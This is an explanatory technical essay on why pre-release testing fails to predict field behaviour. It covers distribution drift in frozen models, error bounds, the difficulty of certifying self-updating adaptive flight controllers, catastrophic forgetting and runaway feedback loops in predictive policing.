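The supplier tested the unit rigorously before the flight, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it with the new rocket's countdown, flight timing and trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Engineers could have run a ground test that fed the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable rotated it, and the Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. They also ran many simulations of complete flights, but used software models instead of the real units, partly because they considered the units already fully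 qualified.

After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. Because the software was deterministic, the same simulation would have failed in May 1996, before the flight. The Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors and to inadequate testing. These explanations are compatible, because the design error was already present on Ariane 4 but caused a failure only under the new conditions of use. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, calls the tests "not sufficiently representative" and promises to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

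### Changed inputs and changed right answers

Engineers could have compared Ariane 5's expected velocity with the 16-bit limit. Such a limit is much harder to state for a model that classifies photographs or answers questions. According to *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022), the fundamental assumption of machine-learning theory is that the training data represent the data the model will receive in use.

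They also point out that one wrong answer usually doesn't count as a bug in such a model, because its developers expect some errors. The requirement applies to its average performance. For example, a customer-service chatbot might have to pass no more than 10% of its calls to human staff. If customers begin asking about different things, an unchanged chatbot can exceed that limit.

Suppose a bank uses a frozen model to send customers' messages to the right team. The model makes errors on 1% of messages about cards and 11% of messages about mortgages. In the test, 90% of messages were about cards, so the error rate was

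0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

If interest rates rise and half the messages are about mortgages, the error rate becomes 6%. If the bank stops offering mortgages and those messages disappear, it falls to 1%. Both are examples of what researchers call *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer to any given message stays the same.

Now suppose customers write the same messages as before, but the bank moves lost cards from the card team to a new fraud team. Messages about lost cards make up 5% of the total, and the model had been sending all of them to the right team. It still sends them to the card team, which is now the wrong one, so the error rate rises from 2% to 7%. This is *concept drift*, a change in the right answers for the same inputs. Both changes are forms of environmental drift.

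In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) also define *label shift*, a change in how common each right answer is. Label shift often accompanies a change in inputs. For instance, if more people ask about mortgages, "mortgage team" is the right answer more often. Holzinger and Colletti note that the forms of drift rarely occur alone in practice.

If the bank repeated its original test after any of these changes, it would get 2% again. To find the current error rate, it needs to test on recent messages if the inputs have changed, and update its list of right answers if those have changed.

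### How much frozen models decline

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early broad comparison in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, making 128 combinations. For each combination they simulated 20,000 deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it some time later. They then divided the model's later error by its error just after training. Performance declined with age in 91% of the combinations, although the researchers had chosen datasets with no abrupt changes.

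The decline was not always gradual. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then quickly got worse, while a linear model remained accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the largest errors grew. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data cannot by itself explain the decline. This is reasonable if they mean that the same drift affects different models differently. But some drift must be involved, even if it is too slight to see in a graph, because a frozen model's expected error can change only if the frequency of its inputs or of their right answers changes.

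Holzinger and Colletti measured the decline over a longer period, using 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained models on all the photographs up to a certain year to classify the person in each as male or female, then tested them on photographs from later years. The most accurate models scored about 93% on new photographs from the training period and averaged about 79% on later ones, so their error rate roughly tripled. A much simpler network started at 69% and dropped by only 7 points. The best models probably lost more accuracy because they relied on fine details that distinguished men from women in particular decades, which became less useful as hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed.

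A good test score can therefore be a poor guide to which model will stay accurate. The pattern did not appear in every task. When the same researchers trained models to sort scientific papers into seven subject categories, most types of model scored about 97% to 98% on a standard measure and lost only about 3 points on later papers. The comparison between types of model is also uncertain, because the models differed in size and the researchers did not run formal significance tests.

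Models that find bugs in software can decline more sharply. In *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025) trained an existing type of bug detector on code from 2012 to 2014. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many bugs it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The score was above 0.8 on code from the same period but below 0.3 on code from 2015 to 2023. This was a pilot study of one detector, but it shows how inputs can change. One kind of bug releases the same memory twice. In a 2012 example, the two releases are a few lines apart in one function. In a 2023 example, they happen because several parts of the program run the same routine at once. Both are bugs, so the right answer has not changed, but a model trained on the simpler kind is unlikely to recognise the other.

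Medical records can change when a hospital changes its practices or the software that stores them. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) reports on models that imitate commercial tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the worst case, performance fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers then investigated technical and clinical changes as possible causes.

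### Old test scores as predictions

A developer choosing a language model has to use old test results to predict how well each model will work later. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested how accurate such predictions are. They gave 19 open models questions from 12 datasets of dated items, such as patents, court citations and medical papers, and used each model's score on one year's items to predict its score on a later year's. The predictions became less accurate as the gap grew from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew most. On a set of programming problems, the average error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the latest available score was 12 months old instead of one month old.

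Two fixed versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent items when predicting scientific citations, but better on more recent questions about the news, so an old score can either underestimate or overestimate later performance. Using the most recent year's score instead of the average of all earlier years reduced the typical prediction error by about a third.

Falling scores do not necessarily mean that a model is out of date. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the later data may be harder, in which case even a newly trained model would do worse. The errors are equally harmful to someone using a frozen model either way, but retraining will help only if the model is out of date. To separate the two explanations, Thomas and colleagues ran another experiment in which they trained small language models on web text from individual years. They compared each with a model trained on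 text from the test year, so that both were tested on equally difficult text. The older model's disadvantage grew with the number of years between its training text and the test text. It was larger when the test text came later than the training text than when it came earlier. This matters for models in use because developers can only train on text from the past.

The people using a model can change, as well as the material. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained 81 models on real requests to chatbots and tested them on requests from later periods, different groups of users or different places. In each of 192 settings, they compared a model trained on mismatched requests with one trained on requests that matched the test, using another language model to judge which response was better. The mismatched model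 lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the training and test requests came from different groups of users.

Seegmiller and Preum describe the 73% as a large drop in performance, but the figure comes from comparing answers, and a model could lose a comparison with a perfectly usable answer if the other was slightly better. The figure therefore does not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong or that the models became 73% worse. The result shows that matching training data gives a consistent advantage, but a developer cannot use it to work out how many more errors users will see.

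A large change in the data can also be harmless. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) studied frozen models that forecast time series, including road traffic, and measured how far the data had shifted in each of nine settings. In seven, the models performed as well as before or better. In one dataset, performance declined most over time at weekends, which had the smallest of that dataset's three measured shifts. The largest shifts were to off-peak periods, when both models improved, possibly because off-peak traffic is easier to predict.

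### A limit on the error rate in the field

These results fit a simple mathematical limit. A *case* is an input together with its right answer, and *B* is the set of cases that the model gets wrong. *B* does not change while the model is frozen. The test error, *P*(*B*), is the probability of drawing a case in *B* under test conditions, and the field error, *Q*(*B*), is the probability of drawing one in the field.

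The *total variation distance* between the test and the field is the largest difference in probability that any set of cases can have between them:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = the maximum of |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)| over all sets of cases *A*

The wrong cases *B* are one such set, so their probability cannot differ by more than this distance. Therefore

field error ≤ test error + TV(*P*, *Q*)

Suppose the bank's model has a test error of 2%, and 5% of the messages in the field are of a kind that the test did not include, such as messages in another language. The other 95% occur in the same proportions as in the test. The distance is then 5%, which limits the field error to 7%. In this example we can also calculate the worst case exactly. If the model gets every new message wrong, the field error is

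0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%

This is slightly below 7% because the new messages replace some on which the model already made errors. If the model gets every new message right, the field error falls to 1.9%. The test included no messages of the new kind, so it cannot show where the true error lies between these two figures.

The inequality also covers changes in the right answers, provided that the distance is between whole cases, meaning messages together with their right answers. When the bank reassigned lost cards to the fraud team, 5% of the cases had a new right answer, so the distance between the old and new cases was 5%. The error rose from 2% to 7%, the maximum the inequality allows. Comparing only the messages, which had not changed, would have given a distance of zero and could wrongly suggest that the error was still 2%.

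A large distance does not imply a large increase in error. When mortgage messages rose from 10% to 50% of the total, the distance was 40%, which limited the error to at most 42%, but the actual error was 6%. The error rises only if the change makes the cases that the model gets wrong more common. If the change makes them rarer, the error falls, which is why the traffic forecasts could improve after a large shift. The same reasoning applies to *Severe but Harmless*, which used a different measure of distance that also did not depend on which cases the models got wrong.

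For software that stores information between inputs, a case also has to include the state. A Scud that arrives after the system has run for 100 hours is a different case from one that arrives after an hour. For the Ariane unit, the test and field trajectories had almost nothing in common, so the distance was close to 100% and the inequality gave no useful bound.

The test error is an estimate. After 3,000 passes and no failures, its 95% upper bound was 0.1%, so a distance of 5% raises the limit on field error to 5.1%. The distance is hard to estimate for photographs or text, because almost every input is new in some detail and the right answers may not be known until much later. Many methods for detecting drift compare recent inputs with test inputs, which can entirely miss changes in the right answers. If a model's parameters change in use, the set *B* changes too, so the inequality no longer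 connects the model's old test error to its current field error.

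## Why testing before release does not cover a system that updates itself

A system that updates itself can correct some of its errors and make new ones, so the error rate from its release tests may not describe the version people are using a month later.

### An answering rule and an update rule

Such a system consists of two rules. One produces the answer:

*y* = *f*(*x*; *w*)

Here *x* is the current input and *w* stands for everything the system has learned so far, such as a controller's gains or a neural network's parameters. The other rule produces the next *w*:

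*w*′ = *U*(*w*, *x*, feedback)

Feedback is information about how good a system's answer was, such as a sensor's measurement of the remaining error or a user's rating. Some systems receive no feedback and learn from the inputs alone.

If testers switch the learning off and run 3,000 cases, every case tests *f* with the released values, *w*₀, and none runs *U*. After release, the system may use *w*₀ only for its first answer.

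A system can change its responses without having an update rule *U*. A gain-scheduled controller switches gains as the aircraft speeds up, but engineers chose every set of gains in advance, so the whole table belongs to *f*. The first part of the FAA's 2016 report, written by NASA researchers, makes the same distinction. It describes an adaptive system as one that refines its parameters according to its performance, and a non-adaptive system as one that has fixed parameters or selects them from a prepared set. Some developers use *U* only during design and remove it before release, which leaves a frozen model.

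In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) define a self-adaptive system more abstractly, as one that generates a sequence of systems, each produced by applying the original system to the previous one. A program that never changes also fits, because it produces the same system at every step. Under this definition, each system in the sequence must meet its goals at least as well as the ones before it. Testers cannot assume this in practice, because a real update rule can make a system worse.

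### Counting the histories

Let a system accept *m* possible inputs. If it has no memory, testers can cover it completely with *m* tests. If it updates itself after every input, its learned values after *T* steps can depend on which inputs arrived and in what order, and the number of possible orders is

*m*ᵀ

With 10 possible inputs and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories, compared with 10 cases for the released version. A computer that simulated a million histories per second would need about 3.2 million years to finish. If each answer also receives feedback of "right" or "wrong", the number of histories rises to 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶.

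This count is a worst case, because different histories can lead to the same *w*. If the system only keeps the average of all its inputs, their order makes no difference, and the 10²⁰ histories fall into about 10 million groups. A computer could test one history from each group in a few seconds.

Fixed programs with memory can have just as many histories, but a reset returns them to a known state. Testers can therefore test short runs, and operators can keep real runs short too. Operators can also reset a learning system to *w*₀, but then they lose whatever it has learned, which is usually why they wanted a learning system.

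Statistical testing is still possible when the number of possible histories is large, because it never tries more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs anyway. Testers could draw whole histories at random, with the probabilities they will have in use, and count each one as a single test. If 3,000 such histories passed, the usual bound of 0.1% would apply to the chance that a history of that length contains a failure. But each test can take a long time. If a history covers a month of operation, running 3,000 of them on one copy of the system takes 250 years. Simulation is much faster, but the simulator must reproduce a realistic month of inputs and feedback, including any effect that the system's own answers have on them.

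Testers can also ignore how the system reached a particular *w* and test different values of *w* directly. Jacklin says engineers generally choose a few values for each parameter and simulate every combination. Three parameters with five values each require 125 runs. But Jacklin and colleagues say a modern adaptive controller typically has dozens of parameters, and 24 with five values each would require about 6 × 10¹⁶ runs. Jacklin concludes that a full set of runs could easily become intractable unless engineers space the values so widely that they leave large regions unexplored, which he thinks a regulator would not accept.

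Even five values per parameter is a crude approximation. The second part of the FAA's report, written by Honeywell researchers, points out that learned parameters are generally real numbers, so a system has infinitely many possible values of *w* even if its designers limit the range. The report suggested dividing those values into classes that the system treats alike, as testers already do with inputs, but said nobody yet knew how to do this for learned values.

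### An alarm that learns what is normal

A small example shows how a deterministic system can pass a test and later respond differently to the same input. An alarm monitors the temperature of a machine. It stores a baseline *b*, its estimate of the normal temperature, and sounds when a reading exceeds *b* by more than 10 degrees. After each reading, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards it:

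*b*′ = *b* + 0.1 × (*x* − *b*)

The engineers release the alarm with *b* = 50. They test it with a reading of 65, which is 15 degrees above the baseline, and the alarm sounds.

In the field, the readings start at 50 and climb by half a degree per step. After 30 steps the machine is at 65 degrees, and the alarm is silent.

| Step | Reading | Baseline | Gap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50.0 | 0.0 | Silent |
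| 10 | 55 | 51.7 | 3.3 | Silent |
| 20 | 60 | 55.6 | 4.4 | Silent |
| 30 | 65 | 60.2 | 4.8 | Silent |

At each step, the baseline closes a tenth of the gap and then the reading rises by another 0.5, so

new gap = 0.9 × old gap + 0.5

If the gap were exactly 5, it would lose 0.5 and gain 0.5 at each step, and so stay at 5. Starting from zero, the gap approaches 5 but never exceeds it. The alarm would therefore stay silent however hot the machine became, as long as the temperature kept rising at that rate. For other rates, the limit is ten times the rise per step. A steady climb of up to 1 degree per step never sets off the alarm, while a climb of 1.5 degrees sets it off at the eleventh step, when the reading is 66.5.

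Nothing in this example is random. If engineers give the same readings to a new copy of the alarm, it will stay silent again. If they give it the same readings in reverse order, it will sound immediately, because 65 now comes first. Repeating a test can also change its result. If they leave the learning on and enter 65 five times in a row, the gap shrinks from 15 to 13.5, 12.2, 10.9 and 9.8, so the alarm sounds four times and is silent on the fifth.

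The alarm can also become too sensitive. A reading of 45 is harmless when the baseline is 50. But if the machine has been running at 30 degrees for a long time, the baseline is close to 30 and a reading of 45 sets off the alarm.

Whether the silence at 65 degrees is a fault depends on what the alarm is for. The alarm has failed if 65 degrees damages the bearings, but it has correctly avoided a false alarm if the machine is fine and the room has simply warmed up over the summer. Someone testing the alarm after a month in use would need to know the current baseline to work out what the update rule should have produced. The Honeywell researchers describe this as a general difficulty, because the exact state of an adaptive system has evolved through learning and cannot be observed, which makes it hard to establish the correct output of a test. Engineers can easily read the alarm's baseline, which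 is a single number, but they may be able to read every parameter in a large network and still not know what the output should be.

### The dispute about determinism

Jacklin and colleagues report an objection by V. Santhanam of Boeing at a 2005 NASA and FAA conference. He pointed out that adaptive software behaves deterministically if it is given the same initial conditions and inputs.

The alarm supports Santhanam's point about determinism. Its update rule is one line of arithmetic, which testers can check like any other code. If the alarm fails in the field, engineers can reproduce the failure exactly, provided someone has kept the initial baseline and all the readings. Testers can also repeat a test on a particular history of readings and get the same result, so the test is evidence of how the alarm behaves with that history.

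But Santhanam's statement has two conditions, and a system in use may satisfy neither. One is that the system receives the same inputs. In his 2006 talk, Jacklin described most controllers as deterministic and the environment they learn from as non-deterministic. Testers cannot know before a flight which gusts, pilot commands and failures the controller will meet. According to the FAA's report, engineers can predict the important characteristics of a conventional system, to some degree, for any given configuration and environment. For an adaptive system, they can do so only if they know its learning history, which they do not have until the learning has happened.

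The other condition is that the system starts from the same state. Jacklin and colleagues show why this can matter with a learner that has a single parameter. The learner changes the parameter in whichever direction reduces the error, and stops when a small change either way would increase it. If the error curve has two valleys, a learner that starts on one side settles in the shallower valley, while an identical learner that starts on the other side reaches the deeper one, where the error is lower. Real controllers with dozens of parameters often have many such valleys. Jacklin and colleagues therefore warn that unless the controller starts in exactly the same way every time, there may be no formal guarantee that it will reach the same solution.

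They then reject the remedy of always starting from the same state, because the controller may have to restart in flight. It might, for example, reboot after the aircraft has lost part of a wing. If it returns to its released gains, which were tested, it has to learn on a damaged aircraft instead of an intact one. If it has saved its latest gains, it starts from values that the testers may never have tried. In either case, the tests may not have included that combination of learned values and aircraft.

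How much the starting state matters depends on the update rule. Two copies of the alarm that start with baselines of 50 and 60 and receive the same readings will differ by about 0.05 degrees after 50 steps, because each update removes a tenth of the difference. A restart therefore affects this alarm only temporarily, but in a learner with two valleys, a small initial difference can become permanent. So the argument about restarts is strong for some adaptive systems and weak for others, while the argument about inputs applies to nearly all of them.

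Rushby seems to contradict Santhanam directly in his slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, where he lists as a difficulty for certification that adaptive control is "not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm". Much of this disagreement is again about whether the learned parameters count as part of the system, because *f* and *U* together are fixed, while *f* with its current *w* keeps changing. Rushby also lists a practical difficulty that does not depend on the definition. Engineers normally verify a controller's stability against a model of the aircraft, but an adaptive controller learns its model at runtime, so the model does not exist when they verify the controller. He thought advanced control theory could overcome this.

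The FAA's report stops using the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" after its section on terminology. It notes that all physical systems contain some randomness, such as sensor noise, and that engineers still call a system predictable if the noise does not noticeably affect its behaviour. The researchers thought certification depended more on whether people could understand, predict and verify the effect of the adaptation.

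*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) compares the software that runs a neural network to an engine that interprets a set of learned rules. The engine is deterministic, and developers could build it to meet the aviation software standard DO-178B. But without evidence about the learned rules, nobody would know what the control system would do. The developers would have verified that the engine works correctly, but they would not have validated its behaviour on the aircraft. The paper suggests calling a system adaptive when conventional safety arguments about it could be misleading.

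Santhanam is therefore right about reproducibility, which answers anyone who thinks adaptive software cannot be tested at all. But reproducibility does not show that release tests predict behaviour in the field, because a prediction needs the inputs in advance. His critics have shown that real histories differ from the tested ones, but not that the system behaves unsafely when they do. A stability proof, for example, can apply to a whole range of histories at once.

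Testing a fixed program on a random sample of inputs provides evidence about the untested inputs too, because the same program will respond to all of them. After an update, a different function responds, so the earlier tests do not provide the same evidence. Santhanam's supporters could object that the critics ask too much of adaptive software, since fixed programs also receive untested inputs, but this objection overlooks that difference.

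### Why a test result applies to one version

Let *B*(*w*) be the set of cases that the system gets wrong when its learned values are *w*. Before release, when the values are *w*₀, testers draw cases at random and check whether any fall in *B*(*w*₀). If none of 3,000 cases do, the set is probably small, and the 95% upper bound on the probability that a random case falls in it is 0.1%. After one update, the set becomes *B*(*w*₁), and nobody has drawn any cases to see how large it is.

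Good results before release imply little about how a system will behave after it updates itself. Suppose an update leaves the answers to all 3,000 tested cases right and makes every other answer wrong. The system would pass the same 3,000 tests again, yet fail almost every time in use. A new random sample of cases would reveal this immediately. Real updates are rarely this extreme, but the release tests cannot rule out such an update. Only the update rule or tests of the new version can give a reason to expect a milder change.

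Leaving the learning on during the tests does not solve the problem, because each case then tests a different version and the last version is tested on only one case. Even if that version passes, the upper bound on its failure probability, at 95% confidence, is 95%.

The feedback can also invalidate the tests. If the testers correct every wrong answer and the system memorises the corrections, it may fail 200 of the 3,000 cases in the first round and none in the second, yet be no better at anything else.

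### How far the error rate can move

An update that changes only a few answers can introduce only a few new errors. The *disagreement rate* between two versions is the share of inputs on which they give different answers, and the share of inputs with new errors cannot exceed it.

Take any case that the later version gets wrong. Either the released version also gets it wrong, or the released version gets it right. The cases that the released version gets wrong have a total probability equal to its error rate. In all the remaining cases, one version is right and the other is wrong, so they must have given different answers. The total probability of those cases is therefore no more than the disagreement rate, and

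later error ≤ tested error + disagreement rate

Suppose the released version has a tested error of 2%, and the system then makes 50 updates that each change 0.1% of its answers. An answer can differ from the original only if at least one of the updates changed it. The disagreement rate between the released version and the current one is therefore at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, and the guaranteed limit on the error is

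2% + 5% = 7%

The updates may have improved the system, and the true error may be far below 7%. The 7% limit is the worst case, in which every update changes a different 0.1% of the answers and every change turns a right answer into a wrong one. Usually some changes correct errors and others undo earlier changes. If the updates changed 5% of the answers in total, correcting all of the original errors and breaking another 3% of answers, the error would be 3%. An engineer who knows only the number and size of the updates can conclude only that the error is between 0% and 7%.

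The guarantee therefore weakens with every update. On these figures, if the owner requires an error of no more than 3%, the system can update ten times before somebody has to collect more evidence. After 980 updates, or a little over 16 hours at one update a minute, the limit reaches 100% and is useless. Real learning systems may well perform better than this, but they can also lose old skills or learn from the effects of their own mistakes, so an engineer cannot assume that the changes cancel out.

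An engineer can often get a much better figure by comparing the released version with the current one. This requires a saved copy of each and a random sample of inputs, but not the correct answers, because the comparison only checks whether the two outputs match. If they match on all 3,000 inputs in the sample, the disagreement rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, however many updates separate the two versions. The result applies only to the current version as saved, and a system that is still learning may already have changed since then.

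The inequality compares both versions on the same mix of cases. If the environment has changed as well, the limit has to include the total variation distance between the test cases and the field cases:

field error ≤ tested error + disagreement rate + TV(*P*, *Q*)

A distance of 5% raises the limit in the example from 7% to 12%.

When outputs are numbers, engineers have to decide how large a difference counts as "a different answer". The learning flight controller whose elevator command rose from 6 degrees to 7.8 would give a different command from its released version on almost every input, since even a tiny change in the gain changes the command slightly. Engineers could ignore differences of less than 0.1 degrees, for example, but they would then have to compare each new version with the released one and not with the version before it. Otherwise, 36 updates that each raised the command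 by 0.05 degrees would take it from 6 degrees to 7.8 without any of them counting as a different answer.

The disagreement rate also counts every changed answer equally, regardless of how much harm the change could do. The released alarm sounds above 60 degrees, but after the slow climb it sounds only above 70.2. The two versions disagree only about readings between those temperatures. If one reading in 1,000 falls in that range, the disagreement rate is only 0.1%, even though the alarm may now miss most of the dangerous readings.

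### When new behaviour is the purpose

Behaving differently from the released version can be useful as well as risky. A controller has to depart from its tested behaviour to cope with damage, so Jacklin considered it only partly reasonable to demand that such a system behave in service as it did under test. Even without damage, a conventional controller usually has to be conservative, because one design must work in a range of conditions. According to the FAA's report, a controller that adapts in use can instead optimise for its current conditions.

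Alexander and colleagues try to specify where an adaptive aircraft controller should match a conventional one and where it should differ. They divide the aircraft's behaviour into three regions: normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. In one of their proposed safety arguments, the adaptive controller must behave like the conventional one in the first two regions, closely enough to make no significant difference to flying qualities. It must also be safe in part of the region where the conventional controller would be unsafe, and its ability to handle damage must not increase the risk where the conventional controller was already safe.

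This is a better requirement than a single limit on disagreement, because it permits large differences only where the original behaviour would have been dangerous. But someone still has to specify what damage the controller can handle. Rushby thought it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, since an aircraft can lose any part of any flight surface, and the part may come off cleanly or stay attached and flap. He concluded that certification might as well assume an undamaged aircraft, with simulations giving weaker assurance about damaged ones.

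Rushby was also sceptical of some common reasons for wanting adaptive controllers. Supporters often cite a DC-10 at Sioux City that lost its hydraulics, leaving the crew to steer with the engines, and a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder moved fully to one side. In both cases he would have preferred a better aircraft to an adaptive controller. He listed an X-15 crash that killed the pilot as a bad experience with adaptive control. He preferred using adaptation to make modest improvements in efficiency, or to replace some of the sets of controller gains that engineers otherwise have to certify separately. There are often as many as 30 of these sets. In those uses, the system could stay much closer to its tested behaviour.

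For a badly damaged aircraft, staying close to the tested behaviour can itself be dangerous. The disagreement inequality also works in the other direction, because each update can repair only the answers it changes:

later error ≥ released version's error − disagreement rate

Suppose the released controller would give the wrong command in 30% of cases after the aircraft loses half an aileron. If the engineers let the adaptive controller's commands differ from the released controller's in at most 5% of cases, it will still be wrong in at least 25%. To let it correct every error, they would have to allow different commands in at least 30% of cases. But then, if the released controller had a 2% error rate in tests on an intact aircraft, they could guarantee only that the adaptive controller's error rate in ordinary flight would be at most 32%.

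## What pushes a learning system away from its tested behaviour

Whether an update improves a system depends on its inputs, such as sensor readings, training examples or user messages. A limit on how many answers the update can change does not show whether those changes will be improvements. Some inputs make a system worse in fairly predictable ways.

### Learning from sensor noise

A flight controller can learn the wrong thing because it is flying well. In his 2006 talk, Jacklin explained this with a controller that learns how much control movement goes with a given change in the aircraft. Suppose the nose moves 1 degree for every 2 degrees of elevator, so the correct gain is 2, as in the earlier example. The learner adjusts its gain *T* to shrink the gap

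Δ*u* − *T* × Δ*y*

where Δ*u* is a movement of the elevator and Δ*y* is the resulting movement of the nose.

But the learner has only the sensor's reading of Δ*y*, which includes noise. If the noise is unrelated to the real movement, the gain that makes the average squared gap smallest is

*T* = 2 × *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

where *s* is the typical size of the nose's real movements and *n* is the typical size of the noise. With noise of 0.1 degrees, the learned gain depends heavily on how much the aircraft is moving:

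| Typical real movement | Learned gain | Elevator command for a 3-degree error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 2.00 | 6 degrees |
| 0.1 degrees | 1.00 | 3 degrees |
| 0.01 degrees | 0.02 | 0.06 degrees |

The noise hardly matters in hard manoeuvres, but in smooth cruising flight the readings are nearly all noise, and the gain drifts towards zero. Jacklin and colleagues describe the same effect in full-sized controllers, where a learner left running tends to produce a "null matrix", a table of zeros. If a gust pitches the nose up by 3 degrees when the gain is near zero, the elevator barely moves. The larger movements that follow give the learner useful data again, so the gain can recover, but by then the aircraft is already off course.

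Good performance can also stop a controller from finishing its learning. Jacklin and colleagues point out that roughly correct parameters are often enough to fly well, and the error and the updates are then close to zero. Steady flight also provides too little variety to correct the parameters. Jacklin explained in 2008 that a learner needs at least six independent sets of readings to find six unknown weights, and in steady flight one set looks much like the next. Two accelerometers on the same wing may also measure the same motion, in which case the second adds no information.

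Release tests can easily miss this fault. Engineers usually want to see how a controller copes with large commands, gusts and failures, but noise matters least in those conditions. If the test stops once the controller has settled down, it will miss the problem, which starts soon afterwards. A long, uneventful simulated flight is therefore more likely to reveal the fault than a violent one.

One remedy is *persistent excitation*, which means adding small deliberate movements to the controls so that the learner always has something to measure. This improves the learning but makes steady flight less smooth. Engineers can also switch the learning off whenever the error is small. Jacklin considered the effects of such fixes hard to verify mathematically but relatively easy to evaluate in simulation. He also cited work showing that fast learning produces instability when the sensors are noisy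 and the aircraft has dynamics that the model leaves out, so speeding up the learning is not a remedy.

### Forgetting old skills

Accurate new data, like noise, can make a system worse at what it has already learned. Training a neural network on a new task can destroy its ability to do an old one, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites McCloskey and Cohen (1989) as an early source on the problem.

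It can happen because a network uses the same parameters for many tasks. Take a tiny model that has two parameters and answers

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

A simple model multiplies each of its two input numbers by a parameter and adds the results. With both parameters at 1, it gives the correct answer of 2 for the input (1, 1). A developer then trains it to answer 3 for a new input, (1, 0). The second parameter has no effect on this input, so training changes only the first, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the answer to the old input is now 4. Parameters of 3 and −1 would have got both answers right, but nothing in the new data favoured that solution.

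Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in a language model with about 3 billion parameters. They *fine-tuned* the model, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. The researchers then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

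The amount of forgetting depended on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task while their performance on the old benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged. With supervised fine-tuning, the same improvement came with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop.

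Their explanation is that the two methods move the model's answers by different amounts. They measure the movement with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For one input, if the original model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the new model gives it with probability π(*y*), the divergence is

KL = sum over all *y* of π₀(*y*) × log(π₀(*y*) / π(*y*))

The researchers average this divergence over inputs from the new task. In one small experiment, a network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Suppose the original network, given an even digit, answers "2" half the time and "4" half the time. A new network that answers "2" 60% of the time and "4" 40% has a divergence of 0.02, while one that answers "2" 99% of the time and "4" 1% has a divergence of 1.61. Both are always right, so they get the same score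 on a test of the new task, but based on these findings the second is likely to have forgotten more.

In that experiment, a curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. They also worked out which set of correct answers would move the network least, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the answers a model learns to give matter more than the algorithm used to train it. Another group found at the same time that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but attributed this to the use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without negative examples and concluded that the advantage comes from training on the model's own answers.

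For the language models, the curve accounted for only 71% of the variation. The divergence is therefore useful as a warning, and developers can calculate it without data on the old tasks, but it does not show which skills a model has lost. To find out, they have to test the old skills again. The release tests cover only some of those skills, since the set of earlier tasks is, as Shenfeld and colleagues note, vast or even unbounded.

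### Decisions that shape the next data

In a feedback loop, the system's outputs affect the data it learns from next, whereas in the examples so far they had little effect on it. Predictive policing is a well-studied case. The software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols, the patrols record more crimes there, and those records go back into the software.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of coloured balls. A district has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each ball stands for one recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. Every day somebody draws a ball at random, the officer patrols that area, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too. The model's assumption that the officer finds crime at the true rate in both areas favours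 the software.

Suppose first that the areas have equal crime rates. In the long run, the share of balls for area A settles at a value determined by chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The software therefore never learns that the crime rates are equal, because the area with more early records gets more patrols, which then produce more records there.

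Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn holds *n*ᴬ balls for A and *n*ᴮ for B, the next ball added will be for B with probability

0.11 × *n*ᴮ / (0.10 × *n*ᴬ + 0.11 × *n*ᴮ)

When B has half the balls, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being B's. When B has 90%, the chance is 90.8%. In both cases B's share tends to rise. No mixture is stable, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn ends up sending the officer only to B, even though B's right share, in proportion to crime, is 52.4%.

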